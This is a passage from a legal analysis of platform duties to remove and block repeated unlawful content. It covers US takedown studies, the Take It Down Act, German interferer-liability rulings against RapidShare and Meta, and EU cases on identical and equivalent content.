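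All the requests in this sample appeared to be automated, but people who sent requests without such software did no better. In a separate sample of more than 1,700 requests to Google Image Search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, the reviewers questioned 70.2 per cent. One person sent more than half of the requests in that sample, and without that person's requests the figure was 36.8 per cent.

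The study also included surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. Most of the services still received few notices and had staff review them. Others received so many that they processed them automatically, and some had gone beyond what the statute required by adopting filters or using hashes to stop removed files from being uploaded again. Smaller services worried that courts and rightsholders would come to expect the same of them.

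Critics attacked the study's data and its funding, much of which came from Google. According to a critique published by the University of Akron, 1,826 requests were too few to represent 108 million, and the sampling procedure was unclear. The first objection is weak, because a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, however large the total. A more serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledged, is that 99.4 per cent of the notices went to Google and none concerned YouTube. In reply, Bridy and Keller point out that neither YouTube nor Facebook supplied notices to the archive. Even if they had, researchers could not have viewed the deleted posts, whereas a page removed from search results usually stays online.

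Some critics also argued that a notice naming the wrong work should count as valid if the page probably infringed some other work. Bridy and Keller answer that Congress specified what a notice must contain. Under the critics' approach, the scope of a notice would no longer depend on the work it identifies, so a host could remove material without a request from anyone entitled to complain about it.

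Newer data from Google show the volume of requests but not their validity. Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* counts 5.25 billion web addresses that copyright owners reported to Google Search between January and late November 2026. In November, 54 per cent of the reported addresses were not in Google's index. These reports were not necessarily mistakes, because Google accepts notices for pages it has not yet indexed and keeps those pages out of future results. A location-based notice, which lists specific addresses, can therefore also apply to future search results.

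Far more studies examine wrongful removal than examine platforms' failure to remove unlawful content. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) notes that many of the studies of wrongful removal come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression. It calls for more data from rightsholders, defamation plaintiffs and others harmed by unlawful content. Without such data, researchers cannot tell how many valid requests platforms ignore.

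### Why a small error rate can produce many wrong blocks

The number of wrong blocks also depends on how rare unlawful material is. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose users upload one million videos, of which 1,000 infringe copyright. A filter catches 99 per cent of the infringing videos and wrongly matches 0.5 per cent of the lawful ones:

| | Videos | Blocked | Left online |
|---|---|---|---|
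| Infringing | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Lawful | 999,000 | 4,995 | 994,005 |

The filter classifies 99.5 per cent of all videos correctly, yet only about one in six of the videos it blocks is infringing. If 100,000 of the million videos were infringing, the same filter would block 99,000 of them and 4,500 lawful ones, so about 96 per cent of its blocks would be correct.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) discuss this problem in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. The percentage of correct decisions is misleading when violations are rare. In the example above, a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.9 per cent. The researchers recommend reporting precision, the share of flagged items that are violations, and recall, the share of violations that the system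 flags. The filter in the example has a recall of 99 per cent and a precision of about 17 per cent.

The calculation supports narrow duties. An exact hash almost never matches the wrong file, so a duty limited to identical copies produces few technical errors even when the targeted file is extremely rare. Extending the duty to edited or equivalent versions raises the false-match rate, and even a slight rise affects a very large number of lawful uploads.

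### The Take It Down Act

Congress imposed a narrow duty of this kind for intimate images. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. Section 3, which took effect on 19 May 2026, requires platforms to remove them on request. It covers real photographs and videos as well as "digital forgeries", such as fake nude images made with AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this section against websites and apps that mainly host user-generated content, including social media, messaging and gaming services. The Act excludes email and broadband providers.

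A valid request has four parts. The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, must sign it. They must identify the image and give enough information for the platform to find it. They must briefly state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and include any information that would help the platform check this. Finally, they must supply contact details. Unlike a copyright notice under section 512, the request does not require a statement under penalty of perjury.

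The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at the latest. Within the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to identify and remove "known identical copies". According to the FTC's guidance, the person does not have to report these duplicates, so a woman who finds her photograph in one post can send a single request, and the platform has to look for the same photograph elsewhere on its service. This resembles the middle position that the U.S. Copyright Office considered for copyright.

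It is less clear how hard the platform must look for copies. If "known" means copies that its staff have already seen, it hardly needs to search at all, but the FTC tells platforms to "find and remove" duplicates. The two are consistent if a copy counts as known once the platform has the reported image and can match other files against it. Pozza and Barlow (2026), in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, think the FTC's letters to platforms go further than the Act's plain text. National Law Review paraphrases the duty as covering "any known copies", which omits "identical", the word that limits the duty most. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of $53,088, so platforms have good reason to want a clear answer. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that people who post the images can also face criminal penalties.

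### Later uploads and edited versions

The Take It Down Act does not expressly require platforms to stop an image from returning. Platforms must act within 48 hours of a request, which fits a search of what is already on the service better than a permanent check of new uploads. If another user posts the same image a month later, the safest course for the person shown in it is to send a new request.

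In its guidance, the FTC asks platforms to "consider" using hashes to prevent removed images from reappearing. The *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, which FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent to large platforms, repeats the advice. The wording is much weaker than for duplicates, which platforms "must" remove, so staydown remains voluntary. A platform that keeps a hash and then ignores a match might still have difficulty arguing that it didn't know about the new copy.

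If "identical" meant containing exactly the same data, the duty would miss many ordinary duplicates, because changing a file's format or compression alters its data. A more sensible reading would include any file that looks the same to a viewer, which a platform could find with a perceptual hash and a strict threshold. A close crop of the photograph is harder to call identical. A new AI-generated fake based on the same photograph is a different image, so the woman would need to report it separately.

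The FTC also asks platforms to share their hashes with two services that help other platforms find the same images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs one for images of minors, also called Take It Down, and StopNCII.org serves adults. A request to one company can therefore lead others that the person never contacted to block the images. The services can exchange hashes without exchanging the images, provided that nobody can reconstruct an image from its hash.

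### Enforcement and objections

According to the FTC (2026), Ferguson sent reminder letters to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X, in the week before the deadline. The agency also opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act on valid requests. Later in May the FTC warned 12 companies that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. These companies offered "nudify" tools, which turn pictures of clothed people into sexual images. The FTC wrote that its warning letters did "not reflect a formal determination" that the companies had broken the law. The letters concerned missing procedures, so they did not settle how thoroughly a platform must search for copies.

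Civil-liberties groups objected to the removal rules before the Act passed. The Act has no counter-notice procedure, so a user whose lawful picture is removed has no statutory way to get it restored. Like section 512, it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, while failing to remove material can be costly. The groups expected that platforms, given 48 hours to decide, would delete whatever anyone reported, which would let people use false requests against journalism, satire or legal pornography. In its guidance, the FTC asks platforms to tell the person who complained what happened to the request, but does not mention the person who posted the image.

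Supporters reply that speed matters more for these images than for most content. A platform can restore a lawful picture removed by mistake, but it cannot undo the viewing and copying of an intimate image that stayed up during a long dispute. This is a strong argument for removing images before hearing objections, but a weaker one for having no counter-notice, because Congress could have let uploaders object after removal.

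The Take It Down Act's duty to remove copies makes false requests more harmful. One false request can remove every matching post on a service, whereas under a location-based rule it would remove only one. Limiting the search to identical copies prevents most technical errors, but it doesn't prevent removals based on a false statement in the original request.

Even an honest request can lead to too much being deleted. If an adult performer reports an unauthorised repost of a picture from her own account, a platform that searches for every identical copy may delete her original as well.

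Matching copies is also difficult on encrypted messaging services, because the provider cannot read the files its users exchange. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* describes systems that compute hashes on the user's device before encryption, and the widespread criticism that these could enable mass surveillance. An encrypted service has grounds to argue that the terms "reasonable efforts" and "known" mean it need not build such a system. Neither term is an express exemption, so the service cannot be sure that the FTC will agree.

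## German courts: one notice covers similar infringements

In Germany, a host that learns of one clear infringement must remove the item and take reasonable steps against others of the same kind, including later uploads by other users. No statute lists these steps. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), the country's highest civil court, has worked them out case by case since 2004. It drew on two doctrines that predate online platforms, one on who is responsible for an infringement and the other on how far an injunction extends.

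### Störerhaftung: liability for contributing to an infringement

*Störerhaftung*, roughly "interferer liability", applies to someone who contributes to another person's infringement without being an infringer or an accomplice. The BGH's *Urheberrechtsverletzung im Internet* (2013), a judgment against the file-hosting service RapidShare, sets out three conditions. The defendant must have contributed willingly, the contribution must have been an adequate cause of the infringement, which excludes highly improbable chains of events, and the defendant must have breached a duty to check that was reasonable in the circumstances. The court adds the third condition because the first two alone would cover almost any company whose service an infringer uses.

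Requiring a host with many lawful uses to inspect every upload would be unreasonable, because it would endanger a legitimate business and conflict with the EU ban on general monitoring. The host's duty to check begins only when someone notifies it of a clear infringement. How much it must then do depends partly on its conduct, and the court expects more of a company that has encouraged infringement.

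A claimant can obtain only removal and an injunction against a *Störer*, not damages. This makes a broad duty easier to defend, since the host may have been merely inattentive. But breaching the injunction is expensive. In a case about an online marketplace, the Nuremberg appeal court (OLG Nürnberg (2023)) threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, or up to six months' detention for the managing director if the company did not pay.

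### Acts that are "the same in core"

German courts read an injunction as also covering acts that are the same in core (*kerngleich*), which means acts that may look different but repeat what made the prohibited act unlawful. Suppose a court forbids a shop to advertise a television as "the cheapest in Germany" because the claim is false. If the order covered only those words, the shop could switch to "Germany's lowest price" and its competitor would have to sue again. The core here is the false claim about price, so the injunction covers both phrases. A false claim about the television's guarantee would need a new case.

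The rule has to stay fairly narrow because a breach leads to a penalty, and the defendant must be able to tell from the judgment what is forbidden. Applying the rule also requires deciding which features of the original act made it unlawful, which is often difficult for speech, as in *Künast v. Meta*, a dispute over a false quotation on Facebook.

Similar infringements are easier to identify in copyright cases, because the core of the infringement is the protected work. In the 2013 RapidShare judgment, the BGH held that infringements are of the same kind if they violate the copyright in the same work, whoever uploads it. A film therefore counts as the same work even if it has a new file name, is in a different format or appears in another user's account.

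### *Internet-Versteigerung I*: counterfeit watches

The court first applied these ideas to an online platform in *Internet-Versteigerung I* ("Internet Auction I"), decided on 11 March 2004. Rolex had sued the auction site Ricardo over counterfeit watches that sellers offered there. According to a summary by MARQUES, an association of trademark owners, the listings openly described the watches as fakes.

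Rolex had complained about particular listings, and the BGH held that Ricardo had to block them promptly and take precautions against further infringements of the same kind. The earlier clear violations gave Ricardo reason to examine other offers of Rolex watches with special care. It could use software to search for suspicious terms and have staff check the results. Ricardo did not have to examine every listing before publication.

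The BGH later recounted that in 2004 it had rejected Rolex's claims for damages and information but revived the claim for an injunction. It sent the case back to establish whether the sellers had been trading commercially, because a private sale does not infringe a trademark. A filter that finds the words "Rolex" and "replica" cannot determine whether a seller is trading commercially, so even a correct match might not be an infringement.

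In a second Rolex case in 2007, the BGH confirmed that the hosting safe harbour does not prevent injunctions. It added that a trademark owner may sue before any infringement occurs if the host's conduct creates a risk of one.

### *Alone in the Dark*: a file name as a search term

RapidShare, a Swiss company, let users upload files of any kind. It offered no index or search function, but gave each uploader a download link. Users posted these links in public "link collections" on other websites, where anyone could search for a film or a game. An infringing file could be easy to find this way even though RapidShare's own site did not list it.

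On 19 August 2008, the games publisher Atari told RapidShare that users could download its game *Alone in the Dark* from the service. RapidShare deleted the file Atari had identified but did not check whether other users had also stored the game. Atari won at first instance but lost on appeal. According to *German Federal Supreme Court rules in the RapidShare case*, a report by the European digital-rights organisation EDRi, the appeal judges accepted that RapidShare had done enough and could not check every file.

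On 12 July 2012, the BGH overturned that decision and sent the case back. According to the court's press release, quoted in *BGH on Liability of Rapidshare* (Husovec, 2012), RapidShare had to block the reported file and also do what was technically and economically reasonable, without endangering its business model, to stop other users from offering the game. It might have breached this duty by not searching stored file names for "Alone in the Dark". The court also considered it reasonable for staff to check a small number of link collections by hand.

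Searching for a game's title is easy but imprecise. It finds copies that an exact hash would miss because someone has compressed the file differently, but it also finds reviews of the game and misses a copy that the uploader has called "holiday photos". The court accepted that a word filter would be incomplete and wanted staff to check the matches.

### *File-Hosting-Dienst*: thousands of titles

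A year later, RapidShare faced a much larger claim from GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and music publishers. GEMA's notices covered more than 4,800 titles. In *File-Hosting-Dienst* ("File-Hosting Service"), decided on 15 August 2013, the BGH held that the number of titles did not weaken the duty. According to the official summary in Betriebs-Berater (2013), a host must check for every work for which it has been notified of a clear infringement.

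The judges also demanded more thorough checks than in Atari's case, because they now had findings that RapidShare itself had encouraged piracy. Lewke (2013) explains in *Federal Supreme Court Clarifies Monitoring Obligations of Rapidshare File-Hosting Service* that the company had advertised that some files had been downloaded 100,000 times, which the court thought possible only for highly attractive, illegal content. RapidShare also let users remain anonymous and awarded them points based on how often others downloaded their files. It therefore had to review link collections comprehensively and regularly, use at least a word filter, and search for further illegal links through general search engines.

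A companion judgment from the same day illustrates these measures with a single film, *Der Vorleser* (released in English as *The Reader*). On 27 November 2009, a distributor notified RapidShare about the film. RapidShare deleted the files listed in the letter, but three days later the film was still available from fourteen other storage locations. All fourteen addresses contained the fragments "orleser" and "DVD". RapidShare claimed to use a word filter, but it had not set the filter to show similar results, so dropping one letter from the title defeated it.

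The company's other precautions did not satisfy the BGH either. Its MD5 filter, based on a cryptographic hash, could detect only identical files. Its deletion tool let rightsholders remove files they already knew about but not search for new ones. It employed 17 people to deal with abuse around the clock, but could not show how intensively they had looked for this film. Although RapidShare had to remove only files on its own servers, the court required it to search Google, Facebook and Twitter for links to them, using automated web crawlers if necessary.

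RapidShare objected that such searches would lead it to delete lawful backup copies. The judges replied that once someone has illegally distributed a work through the service, a new upload of that work creates a risk of further infringement. They saw no evidence that wrongful deletions would threaten the company's survival. This finding addresses the burden on RapidShare but barely addresses the harm to a user who loses the only backup of a film they bought.

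The form of the order also creates a problem for hosts. It prohibited RapidShare from letting others make *Der Vorleser* available in Germany but did not list the searches RapidShare had to carry out, so the company had to infer them from the court's reasons. The judges conceded that this moved part of the dispute to the enforcement stage, where another court would decide whether the company had done enough. They considered this unavoidable because nobody can predict the exact form of future infringements, and pointed out that a host can be punished only if it is at fault.

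### *L'Oréal v. eBay* and the French courts

The German rulings must be compatible with the EU ban on general monitoring. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave them some support in *L'Oréal v. eBay*, decided on 12 July 2011. L'Oréal had sued eBay over counterfeit cosmetics and other goods that infringed its trademarks. The Court held that a national judge may order a marketplace to end existing infringements and to help prevent "further infringements of that kind".

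The Court also held that an order may not require a marketplace to monitor all the data of all its customers to prevent any future infringement. An order also may not impose a general, permanent ban on selling goods under a particular trademark, because many of those sales are lawful. The Court suggested that an order could, for example, have a seller suspended to stop that person from infringing the same trademarks again.

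The example fits the strict "double specificity" test, since both the seller and the trademarks are known. The phrase "of that kind" supports a wider reading, and the Court did not say that judges could go no further than its example. The BGH concluded that its approach was consistent with the ruling. Husovec raised the opposite possibility, that German law is too narrow, because *L'Oréal* arguably requires injunctions to be available even where a host has breached no duty to check.

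France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, rejected staydown on 12 July 2012, the same day as the *Alone in the Dark* judgment. The cases included claims by the film company Bac Films over videos that users had repeatedly posted on Google Video. The Paris appeal court had held that, after one notice, Google should have prevented the same films from reappearing. The Cour de cassation held that this amounted to general monitoring, because Google would have to watch everything it stored to catch reposts for which it had received no new notice. It also found the blocking duty disproportionate because the duty had no time limit.

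Under the same directive, the French judges considered how many files the host would have to examine, while the German judges considered how many works it would have to look for. French owners therefore had to report each new copy, much as American owners do. The objection about time also applies to the German rule, because RapidShare's duty to look for *Der Vorleser* had no stated end.

RapidShare also relied on *Scarlet v. SABAM* (November 2011), in which the EU Court of Justice had rejected a general filter for an internet access provider. The BGH answered that the filter in that case had involved personal information on social networks and that RapidShare was a host, not an access provider. This is unconvincing because the social network case was a separate one, *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012), in which the Court rejected the same kind of filter for a host. A better distinction is that SABAM,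 a Belgian collecting society, wanted a filter for its whole catalogue, whereas RapidShare had to look only for works that someone had already found on its service.

### *YouTube and Cyando*: from contributor to infringer

For years, the BGH held that hosts were liable only as *Störer*, unless they deliberately worked with infringing users. In 2018, it asked the Court of Justice in two cases whether platforms might themselves be infringing copyright. One case concerned music on YouTube and had its first judgment in 2010 (BGH (2018)). In the other, the scientific publisher Elsevier sued Cyando, which ran the file host Uploaded.

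The Court of Justice answered on 22 June 2021 in *YouTube and Cyando*. The EU Copyright Directive gives authors the exclusive right to communicate their works to the public, which includes making them available online. A platform itself infringes this right if it plays an indispensable role in making a work available and acts deliberately. Running a platform that some people misuse is not enough, but a platform infringes if it leaves a work online after learning of the specific infringement, or if it knowingly promotes infringement, for example through a business model that rewards it. It also infringes if it knows, or ought to know, that users generally infringe copyright there but fails to adopt the technical measures that a diligent operator would use.

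The Court also accepted the basic structure of *Störerhaftung*. National law may require a copyright owner to notify the host before seeking an injunction. The owner can then seek one if the host fails to remove the content promptly or to ensure that "such infringements do not recur". This position is hard to reconcile with the French view that preventing recurrence always amounts to general monitoring.

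On 2 June 2022, the BGH applied the answer in several cases, including *YouTube II* and two about Uploaded. One of these, BGH (2022), concerned the album *Offline* by the band Guano Apes. The lawyer Jan Bernd Nordemann describes the new position in Wolters Kluwer's *Germany*:

| | *Störerhaftung* | Liability as an infringer |
|---|---|---|
| The host's role | Contributor to a user's infringement | Infringer in its own right |
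| What can make it liable | Failing to act on notice of a clear infringement | The same failure, inadequate technical measures, or knowingly promoting infringement |
| Items covered after a notice | The same work, from any user | The same work, from any user |
| Remedies | Removal and an injunction | Removal, an injunction and damages |

The scope of a notice therefore stayed roughly the same, but the consequences of ignoring it became more serious. The host must block the reported file, prevent identical uploads, and look for similar infringements that are already on the service or may appear later. Nordemann calls these similar infringements "identical at its core". A host is too slow if the content is still online two days after a notice, a standard that is hard for a small host to meet when a complaint arrives on a Friday evening.

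According to the official summary of *YouTube II*, the duty to take technical measures applies to an operator that knows, or ought to know, "in a general sense" that users are infringing copyright. No notice about a particular work is needed. This is nearly the opposite of the American rule in *Viacom v. YouTube*, which required knowledge of specific infringements. Reporting buttons and takedown forms do not satisfy the German duty, because they only respond to complaints. The BGH did not decide whether Content ID would be enough. Nordemann thinks that a filter which finds only identical files would not be, and the court's earlier criticism of RapidShare's MD5 filter supports his view.

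Uploaded was an extreme case. The courts found that 90 to 96 per cent of its files were infringing, so a filter there would block far fewer lawful files than one on an ordinary cloud-storage service. A separate German statute, which implements Article 17 of the newer EU copyright directive, now covers the largest content-sharing platforms, so the 2022 rulings matter most for hosts it does not cover.

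### *Manhattan Bridge*: the same photograph in a different listing

Online marketplaces are outside that statute. In *Manhattan Bridge*, decided on 23 October 2024, the BGH considered how much of the staydown duty should apply to them. According to IPKat's (2023) account of the appeal, a photographer found that advertisements for a television used his picture of the bridge and led to an offer on the marketplace Rakuten. A seller had uploaded the picture, and the television itself did not infringe copyright.

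The court extended the 2022 principles to marketplaces. After notice of a clear infringement, the operator must check its listings for similar ones, as far as is technically and economically reasonable. But the court defined "similar" more narrowly than in the RapidShare cases. If only the presentation of a listing infringes copyright, the operator normally has to look only for "similarly presented listings", not for every use of the work. The quoted wording is from Nordemann's translation in Wolters Kluwer's *German news on the EU liability concept for indirect infringers of copyright*.

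A second television listing with the same photograph would be covered. A listing for a book with the photograph on its cover probably would not be. A matching program might find both, but the book's publisher might have a licence. The protected work determined the scope of RapidShare's duty. For a marketplace, the scope also depends on how the seller uses the work, so the test is closer to the original same-in-core rule.

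The photographer also objected to the copy of his picture that the seller had made on Rakuten's servers. The court declined to treat Rakuten as an infringer for this copying, because the seller alone had controlled it. The court considered *Störerhaftung* as a fallback but rejected that too, because the copying was over before Rakuten learned of it. Nordemann welcomes the decision to include marketplaces but sees good reasons for one EU standard covering both rights.

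It is still unclear how far the new liability extends. In July 2025, the court asked the Court of Justice whether the same criteria apply to content delivery networks, which store temporary copies of websites around the world to speed up access (BGH (2025)). Outside copyright, a German body that enforces fair-competition rules is suing Amazon over product listings with outdated energy-efficiency labels. Heuking (2025) reports that Amazon removed the listings it was told about, but similar ones soon appeared. The body wants a binding ruling on how much a marketplace must do about its sellers' breaches of competition law.

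### When a publisher must pursue copies of its own report

All these hosts could delete the files at issue, but a newspaper that publishes something false may find copies on websites it does not control. On 31 March 2026, the BGH decided what the newspaper must do about those copies (*Grenzen der Haftung für Drittveröffentlichungen und Anforderungen an die Bestimmtheit bei Hinwirkungsansprüchen*, 2026).

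In January 2022, the tabloid *Bild* reported that the singer Helene Fischer had given birth at home. She had given birth in a clinic. Some websites copied the article, while other media wrote their own stories that cited *Bild* as the source. *Bild* agreed not to repeat the claim and published corrections, but the copies and the other stories stayed online. Fischer asked the courts to make *Bild* search Google and Bing for her name and the German word for home birth, find every publication that repeated the claim with a reference to *Bild*'s report, and try to have the claim removed.

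The court held that *Bild* is responsible for copies of the article but not for independent reports. People on the internet routinely link to, share and copy articles, so copying is a typical danger of publishing online, and *Bild* created that danger. The editors who publish an independent report decide for themselves whether to cover the story and in what context, and they could equally have picked it up from the printed paper. The court left open whether a news agency, which supplies stories for others to reprint, might have a wider responsibility.

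This differs from the RapidShare rule, under which any new copy of the work counted, whoever posted it. Here, if two articles make the same false statement about the same person, *Bild* has to act only on the one that copies *Bild*'s text, because the court was deciding who is responsible for each article, not whether the articles are equivalent. Fischer can still take action against the media that published their own versions.

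The ruling also limits the duty in time. German law distinguishes a claim for removal, which ends an existing violation, from a claim for an injunction, which prevents future ones. Fischer's remaining claim was for removal, so the judgment could require *Bild* to pursue only publications that were online at the last court hearing on the facts, not copies posted later.

*Bild* must contact someone responsible for each website that hosts a copy, explain that the claim is untrue and ask for its removal. This duty applies only if the claim is provably false and the effort is reasonable given the harm. The corrections were not enough because they did not ensure that the operators of the other sites learned of the error. The duty includes copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The Berlin appeal court had excluded these because ordinary search engines do not find them, but the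 BGH held that the harm continues as long as people can retrieve them through a targeted search. The BGH considered their smaller audience when assessing how much effort was reasonable.

heise online's *Digital Cleaning Crew* states that publishers "must delete" false reports from such archives, which goes too far. *Bild* has to ask, and as the same article explains, it does not have to guarantee the result. The order is also limited to the false statement, so an archive could comply by removing the sentence about a home birth and keeping the rest of the article.

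Fischer won only for the copies she had listed by address, and the court made her pay 83 per cent of the costs of the appeals. The judges considered the effort required of *Bild* reasonable partly because it did not have to find the copies itself and needed to contact only two operators. They did not entirely rule out a duty to search. They accepted that Fischer's description of the search was precise enough for a court order, and rejected her broader requests because these covered independent reports and, in the original version, future publications. The court has therefore not yet decided whether a publisher must comply with a request to search only for existing copies of its own article.

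## Defamatory posts on Facebook: identical and equivalent content

In a copyright case, a host can search for the protected work, but in a defamation case it has to search for a statement, which other users can reword, repeat with approval or quote to deny it. Two Green politicians, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek in Austria and Renate Künast in Germany, have sued Facebook over how far it must search after one complaint. The Court of Justice of the European Union set a test for equivalent content in the Austrian case in 2019. In October 2026, German judges in Künast's case asked the same court how much checking a platform must do.

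### *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*

In April 2016, a Facebook user shared a magazine article reporting that the Austrian Greens wanted to keep a minimum income for refugees. Facebook's preview of the article included a photograph of Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the party in parliament. The user added a comment that called her a "lousy traitor of the people" and a "corrupt oaf", and called the Greens a "fascist party". In July she asked Facebook to delete the comment, but it stayed online.

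In December, the Commercial Court in Vienna issued an interim injunction ordering Facebook to stop distributing photographs of her if the accompanying text made the same allegations, word for word or with an equivalent meaning. Facebook blocked the original post in Austria. The appeal court in Vienna upheld the order for identical wording. For equivalent wording, it limited the order to posts that she or someone else had brought to Facebook's attention. Both sides appealed again, and the Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU ban on general monitoring allowed such an order.

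On 3 October 2019 (case C-18/18), the Court ruled that a national court may order a host to remove all content identical to content already declared unlawful, whoever posted it. It reasoned that other users may well repost the unlawful content, because information spreads quickly on a social network, and that searching for content a judge has already examined is monitoring in a specific case.

The Court thought that an order confined to the exact wording would be too easy to evade. A user could change a few words, and the victim would have to start new proceedings. A national court may therefore include equivalent content, on three conditions:

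1. The post conveys a message that "remains essentially unchanged" from the one declared unlawful.
2. It contains the elements that the injunction specifies.
3. The differences in wording do not require the host "to carry out an independent assessment" of the content.

The specified elements can include the name of the person concerned and the circumstances of the original infringement. The Court reasoned that a host with this information can use automated search tools and need not decide for itself what is unlawful. Suppose an injunction specifies Glawischnig-Piesczek's name, her photograph and the words "corrupt oaf". It could also cover a post that misspells "corrupt", since the message is the same. A post that accuses her of taking money from a particular company would fall outside the injunction, because Facebook would have to investigate whether this new allegation was true.

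Advocate General Szpunar had advised the Court to let national courts extend an order to identical posts by anyone, but to equivalent posts only if the original user made them. The Court did not adopt this limit, so its ruling is incompatible with the strict "double specificity" test.

The ruling concerns what a court may order after finding content unlawful. It does not establish that a private complaint alone obliges a host to look for equivalent content. This distinction mattered in Künast's case because she argued that Facebook's duty began with a letter from her lawyer.

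The Court also held that the E-Commerce Directive sets no territorial limit on these orders, so a national court may require worldwide removal "within the framework of the relevant international law". In *Google v. CNIL*, decided nine days earlier, the Court had similarly said that EU law does not oblige a search engine to remove links from its results worldwide, but does not stop national authorities from ordering it to do so. Global orders are problematic because an insult that is unlawful in Austria may be protected political speech in the United States, where readers would also lose access to it.

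### Filters and context

The main objection to the ruling is that filters cannot take context into account. A search for Glawischnig-Piesczek's photograph and the words "corrupt oaf" would also find a newspaper report on the judgment, a supporter's post condemning the insult and a law lecturer's slides. All three contain everything the injunction specifies. The Court discussed balancing the interests involved but said little about the freedom of expression of the people whose posts a filter would remove by mistake.

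The first condition already places these posts outside what an order may cover, since a report that someone insulted a politician does not convey the insult as its own message. But the host still has to tell such a report from the insult itself, which usually means that someone has to read the post. The third condition is meant to spare the host that kind of judgement. A host worried about fines could delete every match without reading any of them.

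The test works better for changes in wording than for changes in framing. Software can recognise a misspelling or a swapped adjective without much risk, but it is far less reliable at telling whether a user endorses the words or is criticising them, even when the words are identical. On Facebook, users often supply that framing in a line of text above a picture, and most of the argument in *Künast v. Meta* is about those lines.

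### The invented Künast quotation

In 2010, Künast took part in a television discussion with the author Thilo Sarrazin and the politician Aygül Özkan. Sarrazin got Özkan's surname wrong, and Künast told him that integration begins with "you as a German" remembering her name. Nicolaus (2026), in *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*, traces the invented quotation to this remark. In the false version, integration begins with "you as a German" learning Turkish.

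By 2015 the false quotation was circulating on Facebook as a picture meme showing it with Künast's photograph, her name and her party's name. She publicly denied having said it, filed a criminal complaint and won cases in Frankfurt and Cologne against people who had spread it. Fact-checkers working for Facebook labelled the meme as misinformation and called the quotation invented. Users kept posting the meme at new URLs, by uploading it again or using Facebook's "share" button, including in private groups where Künast could not see it.

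According to the Frankfurt Regional Court (LG Frankfurt, 2022), users had cropped the picture, changed its resolution, added frames and colour filters, underlined words or made typing errors. Some versions differed from others by only a few pixels, enough to prevent an exact hash from matching. Many had a caption in which the user commented on the picture.

On 28 February 2021, Künast reported one copy through Facebook's complaints form, giving its address and citing the criminal offence of defamation. Facebook replied that it could not see anything unlawful. On 1 April her lawyer explained in a letter that the quotation was false, gave the addresses of this copy and a second one, and demanded the removal of all identical and equivalent memes on the platform. By the deadline of 12 April, Facebook had blocked only the first copy. It asked her to send the addresses of any others.

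Künast sued on 23 April. Facebook blocked the second copy in May, a third in June and a fourth in August, as each came up in the dispute. It also said that it had voluntarily used software to find and block "identical" and "almost identical" copies in Germany. In January 2022, however, Künast's lawyers named three more copies. These used the same picture as the first copy and differed only in their captions. One caption asked whether "the old woman" was crazy, and another said that Künast belonged behind bars. Facebook blocked them in Germany by 18 January, almost eleven months after her first report.

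### The regional court's judgment of 2022

The regional court ruled for Künast on 8 April 2022. It prohibited Meta, Facebook's parent company, from letting users make identical versions of the meme, or versions with the same core, publicly available on the platform. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The core was the false impression that Künast had said the sentence, so the ban covered every meme that created this impression.

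Künast sought the removal only of versions that were on the platform on the day the judgment became final, and the court accepted that she could limit her claim this way. The order therefore required Meta to search existing posts but not to screen new uploads.

Meta argued that it was responsible only for the addresses Künast had reported. The court answered that she had to identify the infringement clearly enough for Meta to recognise it, which she had done with one address and an explanation. It saw no reason for her to repeat the explanation for every copy. On this reasoning, a host's responsibility depends on whether it knows that the quotation is false, whereas a purely location-based rule would require it to know about the particular post.

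The harder dispute was about captions. Both sides agreed that software could find the memes by comparing hashes loosely and then checking the candidates with other tools, including text recognition. They also agreed that software could not reliably determine whether a caption made a post lawful by exposing the quotation as false, so a person had to decide. Meta said that EU law did not allow a court to require such a decision, because it would be the independent assessment that the Court of Justice had ruled out.

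The regional court answered that Meta did not have to assess whether the false quotation was unlawful, because the judgment had settled that. Meta's moderators had to decide only whether a post spread the quotation or exposed it as false. The court added that they already made this decision whenever a user reported a post. The only change was that software, rather than Künast, would find the posts. They would have to review only the limited number of matches, not everything Meta's 2.9 billion users uploaded.

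The second answer is strong on cost, because Meta had argued that the checks were legally unreasonable but had offered nothing to show that they were technically or economically so. The first answer is more vulnerable. The Court of Justice referred to assessment of "that content", meaning the equivalent post, and expected automated tools to do the searching. It did not say that a host may be required to assess content as long as a court has settled the main legal question. A moderator who reads a sarcastic caption and decides what its writer meant is assessing the post, even if the quotation is undoubtedly false.

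The timing is another problem for the first answer. The court found that Meta had breached its duty by not searching promptly after the letter of April 2021, which came a year before the judgment that settled the legal question. Courts had already ruled against individual users, and Meta did not dispute that the quotation was false, so the gap did little practical harm here. If the truth of a statement were contested, a host that received such a letter would have to decide for itself whether the statement was unlawful before starting to search.

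The regional court also awarded Künast €10,000. German courts do not normally award damages against a *Störer*, but this court treated Meta as having assisted the users by failing to act. It considered the injury serious because a false quotation makes the victim appear as a witness against herself, and it wanted to deter Meta from repeating its conduct. Meta probably did not help its case by suggesting that readers could take the false quotation as a call to welcome immigrants, and that the real remark made a similar point. The court cited the abusive comments under the posts as evidence of how people actually understood the quotation.

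### The appeal judgment of 2024 and a deepfake doctor

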